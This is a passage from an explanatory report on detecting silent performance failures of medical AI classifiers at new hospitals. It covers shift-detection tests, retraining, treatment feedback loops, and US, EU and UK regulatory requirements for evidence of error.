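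The limit depends on the assumption about false flags, which B can't check without labels. A new scanner might cause the second model to rate easy images as difficult, which would add false flags and could set off a false alarm. Even if the assumption holds, B can miss failures, because the flagged share doesn't rise when a shift causes errors on images that the second model rates as easy.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained each model on one state's data from 2014, then after 3,300 cases switched to data from another state or year. The alarm detected 48% of the harmful shifts, at case 3,727 on average, and about 2% of its alarms were false. They counted any increase in error as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may have been small. Averaging the predicted errors detected only 1%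 of the harmful shifts. A hospital could start labelling cases when an alarm like this goes off, but it would be unwise to treat the absence of an alarm as reassurance.

Disagreement between models, which Rosenfeld and Garg used to bound error, can also be used to detect harmful shift. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, train new models to do well on the source data while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on a batch of unlabelled target cases. Disagreeing is easier when the target cases are unfamiliar, because a model that is right on source cases tends to agree with the classifier on similar ones. They run the same procedure on source cases to measure how much disagreement is normal, and flag a harmful shift if the target batch produces significantly more.

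Marchant and colleagues, who found the flaw in how such models learn to disagree, tried a corrected training objective on a set of heart-disease records with five levels of severity. They measured the alarm by its AUROC, here the chance that a shifted batch looks more suspicious than an unshifted one:

| Patients in the batch | Original objective | Corrected objective |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
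| 20 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.00 |

No method that counts errors could detect a shift as quickly as this test, which can do it from ten unlabelled patients. But the correction makes no difference to a two-class classifier like hospital B's. The test also assumes covariate shift, and disagreement shows only that the classifier could be wrong on the new cases. The test is meant to be run once, so a hospital that ran it every month would face the 71% problem again.

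### Updating the model

An alarm is useful only if the hospital can act on it. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and repair on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicted whether patients on general medical wards would die within two weeks. The detector used no labels. It tested whether the distribution of the model's outputs differed between new and earlier patients.

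The detector found shifts between academic and community hospitals, in patients from nursing homes, and when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. It found none between men and women or when two hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. It also found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but using a 14-day window, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

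The detector can't show whether a shift is harmful, so Subasri and colleagues used recorded deaths to check. After the changes in blood tests, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 and over and raised it by 0.07 for younger ones. A second measure, which depends more on how well the model identifies the rare deaths, fell for both groups.

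In a simulated deployment from March 2019 to August 2020, retraining the model whenever a detector found a shift in the data worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. Retraining worked best with the most recent 60 days of data, but training for too long made the model forget what it had learned earlier.

Updating reportedly raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with not updating. This gain is hard to believe. The AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, which is close to guessing. The same kind of model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 across the main groups of diagnoses, and the detector found no overall shift for the pandemic. Updating may well have helped, but 0.44 is not a sound estimate of the improvement.

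When hospital B updates the program, the old bound also no longer applies, because the updated program is a different classifier. B would need to test it on labelled patients whose records were not used in the retraining. A hospital that uses all its recent labels for retraining has none left to test the new version.

### When a useful alert changes the outcome

All of these methods compare predictions with outcomes at some point, and a successful prediction can change the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see a high risk, give fluids and hydrocortisone, and prevent the drop, so the correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

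Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop low blood pressure without treatment, and misses another 20 who would. Its sensitivity is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its positive predictive value is 60%. If doctors prevent half of the 60 cases, the records show 30 cases among the flagged patients and 20 among the others. Sensitivity then appears to be 60% and positive predictive value 30%. The model is as good as before, but monitoring based on these records would show it getting much worse. A confidence sequence can't correct this, because its guarantee covers only the recorded outcomes.

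Retraining on these records could be harmful. The new model would learn that patients with these warning signs seldom develop low blood pressure, and it would lower their scores. Doctors might then no longer treat them in time. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that such updates can remove useful signals from a model, and calls for methods that distinguish real shifts from the effects of treatment.

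Feedback may explain part of the drift that Kopanitsa measured. The two systems that lost the most calibration prompted staff to act, one through an escalation list for ward teams and the other through a sepsis alert. The other two systems only displayed information to doctors who were already reviewing a case. But the first two also had the largest increases in missing inputs, and Kopanitsa did not model feedback, so the study can't separate the two explanations. Feedback affects counts of missing or late inputs less, because staff can record them before treatment begins.

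Hospital B can check its classifier more easily than a hospital that predicts future events. Its classifier detects disease that is already present, so a CT scan soon after the X-ray can confirm the diagnosis before treatment has had much effect. Hospital B still has to choose the patients for those scans at random, as in its first audit.

A sepsis or deterioration model has no such early check. A hospital could hide the model's scores for a small random group of patients and measure the error rate from their outcomes, which the alert would not have affected. But this would withhold the alert from patients it might have helped, which is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alert works.

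## What evidence of error do regulators and hospitals ask for?

Regulators mostly ask for evidence from the company that makes a classifier, before the product goes on sale. The company has to show that the product worked on a set of test cases. Some rules require a margin of error around the results, but none of those described below requires a bound on the error rate at the hospital that buys the product.

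### What US clearance rests on

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software in the United States as a medical device. Its public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after an update on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the total a year earlier as 1,451. The true number is probably higher, because the FDA finds devices for the list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the list is not comprehensive.

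According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most of these devices reached the market through 510(k), a route meant for products of moderate risk. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance to one already legally on sale. If the older device was tested only at hospitals like A, a new classifier can match it without anyone learning how either performs at a hospital like B.

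Some types of device also have rules of their own. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, contains one for software that looks for eye disease in retinal images. The company must:

- report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, each with a confidence interval
- test the software "under anticipated conditions of use"
- measure how much results vary with the camera and the person operating it
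- justify any analysis that treats several images of one patient as independent

This is stricter than the practice in much published research, since over half of the MICCAI papers surveyed earlier gave no measure of uncertainty. But the rule doesn't specify a confidence level for the intervals or a minimum sensitivity. A separate eCFR rule, for software that characterises lesions on scans, requires a test planned in advance of whether the software improves doctors' readings, which is closer to what matters for patients than an error rate is.

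### Three sites and a confidence interval

The FDA's broader advice is in draft guidance from January 2025, which is not binding and not yet final. The FDA recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates, and separate results by patient group, hospital and type of equipment. It also says test data should generally come from hospitals that played no part in developing the model. The draft warns that a model may learn to recognise a scanner if all the diseased patients were imaged on the same one, which is the flaw that ruined the early COVID-19 classifiers. It also notes that a manufacturer and a health system can define "sex" differently in their data.

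The draft suggests that "at least three" geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Three is much better than one but still a small sample of hospitals. If a company picked three hospitals at random and the classifier met its target at all of them, it could still fail at up to 63% of hospitals, by the zero-miss calculation used earlier for sick patients. A classifier that failed at 63% of hospitals would have about a 5% chance (0.37<sup>3</sup>) of passing at all three. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier fails at no more than 5% of hospitals, the company would need 59 hospitals without a failure. In practice companies don't choose their test sites at random, so the true failure rate could be higher than these calculations suggest.

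A confidence interval doesn't solve this if the company pools its sites. Suppose each of the three hospitals supplies 500 sick patients, and the classifier misses 5% of them at the first, 10% at the second and 15% at the third. The pooled miss rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 8.5% to 11.6%, which excludes the observed rates at the first and third hospitals. The interval describes a mix of patients that no single hospital has, and the miss rate at a fourth hospital could fall well outside it. The site-by-site results that the draft asks for would at least show how much the rate varies between hospitals.

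### Updates and monitoring

US device law rests on the assumption that a product stays much the same after clearance, and a significant change normally requires a new application. Since 2022, a company has been able to make changes without applying again if the FDA has authorised them in a predetermined change control plan, which lists each intended change and how the company will test it. Fixing the test before seeing the results is good statistical practice. But the plan covers changes to the device, and in Grampian the scanners changed while the AI program stayed the same.

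The FDA is still collecting ideas and building tools to deal with changes at the hospital. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, and the trade magazine 24x7 reports that the request dealt with "performance drift". FDA scientists are working on software that detects changes in a device's inputs and monitors its outputs, as part of the agency's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* programme. Congress has asked the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after deployment.

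The most concrete step so far is the FDA's contract with ECRI, a non-profit that works on the safety of medical technology. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026, and ECRI (2026) confirmed it two weeks later. ECRI will recruit US hospitals to help measure how AI devices perform in use. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), recruitment will run until March 2027, ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data, and the results will appear on public dashboards.

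This could produce the first national picture of silent failures. Its value to hospital B will depend on which hospitals take part and what they report. The hospitals that volunteer will probably be those with staff to spare for monitoring, and a national average can hide poor performance at one hospital. A dashboard also needs true diagnoses, because a failure like the one at Michigan could easily go unnoticed in counts of inputs and alerts.

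### Plans for generative AI

The FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI by September 2026. On 18 August, it published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of such devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Those two factors also determine how low an error bound has to be and how often it may fail, so the scheme would be a sensible basis for setting error limits.

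The paper drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October, include finalizing the 2025 draft and issuing a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Neither document would be legally binding.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

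The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies most diagnostic AI as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the company measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its operating environment, which is the closest the Act comes to mentioning distribution shift. Article 15 doesn't set a numerical threshold for "appropriate" or require a confidence interval.

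Other articles of the EU AI Act require companies to monitor their systems after sale, and users such as hospitals to watch how the systems operate and report serious problems. None of these requirements applies to medical devices yet. The original Act set August 2027 as the start date, and the amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 put it back to August 2028 at the latest. Until then, these devices need only meet the EU's existing device rules, which already require clinical evidence and monitoring by the manufacturer.

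In Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices more actively. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission in 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. MHRA officials discussed frameworks for generative AI with their American counterparts in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The health service can be more cautious than the regulator. Yesil reports that draft guidance would limit five prostate-imaging tools to a two-year trial instead of full adoption.

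The main texts compare with hospital B's needs as follows:

| Text | Binding on device makers now? | Statistical confidence | Performance at new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on retinal software | Yes | Interval for every measure, level not specified | Tests under anticipated conditions, with variation between cameras and users |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | No | Interval for every estimate | Test sites separate from development sites, perhaps three or more |
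| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not yet | None required | Resilience to errors and inconsistencies |

Both American texts call for a measure of uncertainty, and all three address, to some extent, conditions that differ from the laboratory's. But a company could satisfy any of them without stating an upper bound on the miss rate at hospital B.

### What the public record shows about cleared devices

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021) reviewed the public summaries of 130 devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 93 of them, the summary reported no test at more than one site. Only 17 of the 130 summaries mentioned considering performance in different demographic groups. For 126 of the devices, the tests used only past data.

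Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and medical journals for AI medical devices authorised up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Three devices had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Most of the studies were observational, and few analysed patient groups separately.

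Both counts cover only public information, which leaves out some of the testing companies did. The FDA states that its summaries omit most of the information in an application. A device may have passed a careful test at ten hospitals, with results that only the company and the FDA have seen. Those results may reassure the regulator, but hospital B has no access to them and so can't use them.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices authorised up to November 2024 and found that 60 of them had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. The lack of validation may not have caused the recalls, because companies that skip clinical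 tests could also be careless in other ways. But if hospitals were the first to test some products properly, we would expect early recalls for measurement errors.

A recall starts with someone noticing a problem, so the lack of one doesn't show that the other 890 devices work well. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and ECRI has extended its own reporting network to AI, but such systems are best at catching events that look wrong when they happen. A single missed pneumonia doesn't look unusual, since every classifier misses some. Detecting that the miss rate has risen from 10% to 30% requires counting many cases.

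### Who tests at the hospital?

Many hospitals check their models themselves. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025) analysed a national survey for 2023 and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a large audit to a quick look at 50 cases. The survey also covers predictive models in general, such as those that forecast which patients will deteriorate, so the shares could differ for image classifiers.

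It is unclear who is responsible when a hospital does no testing. The FDA regulates the company and its product, and US device rules don't require a hospital to repeat the company's tests on local patients. The 2025 draft would have a company describe monitoring tools in its labelling if users need to monitor the product to keep it safe. That could pass the monitoring to the hospital without ensuring that anyone there has time for it. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, helped write 2025 guidance that recommends local validation, but hospitals don't have to follow it.

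In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026), Schabacker says that before a health system introduces a tool, it should decide who has the authority to override the output, suspend the tool across a department, and judge when it is safe to switch on again. He also doubts that having a doctor look at each image is much protection unless the hospital checks how often that doctor catches serious errors, and the experiments on automation bias support him.

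The current regulatory system is a poor fit for models that hospitals build for themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. A model used at the hospital that built it avoids the shift between hospitals, at least at first, though it can still drift over time.

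### Monitor afterwards or test first?

The case for relying on existing rules and on monitoring after sale is reasonable. No test before sale can cover every hospital, performance changes later, and strict requirements delay useful products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's aim of ensuring safety but warns that a badly judged framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. According to the Congressional Research Service, some parties think the FDA needs no new powers, and one idea under consideration was to exempt several types of AI radiology device from the 510(k) process.

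Hospitals worry about the work that monitoring involves. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, asked the FDA to focus monitoring on higher-risk devices and to address the lack of resources and infrastructure, according to 24x7.

Critics say that FDA clearance provides too little evidence of how a device will perform at a particular hospital. Lunde argues that clearance alone should no longer count as proof that a device is ready for use. Clearance often makes worldwide sales possible, and Lunde warns that poorly tested devices could reach poorer countries without local validation. Schabacker advises buyers to ask whose data the company used and to use the answer to decide where they need a local evaluation.

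The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a local audit and monitoring that can detect missed disease both require confirmed diagnoses for a random sample of the hospital's own patients. A hospital that can collect these diagnoses for monitoring can therefore collect them for a test before doctors use the classifier. The two approaches differ in whether doctors see the classifier's output while the evidence comes in. With few confirmed diagnoses, B's monitoring could take more than a year to raise an alarm, and doctors would be acting on a bad classifier's output all that time. In a silent run, where doctors don't see the output, collecting the same diagnoses would put no patient at risk from it, though B would go without the classifier's help if it turned out to be good.

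Monitoring without labels is much cheaper, but people disagree about it. Harvey (2026) observes in *Sharp focus* that Britain, the EU and the United States spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use. He thinks this could benefit patients and developers, but only if someone enforces the monitoring and pays for it.
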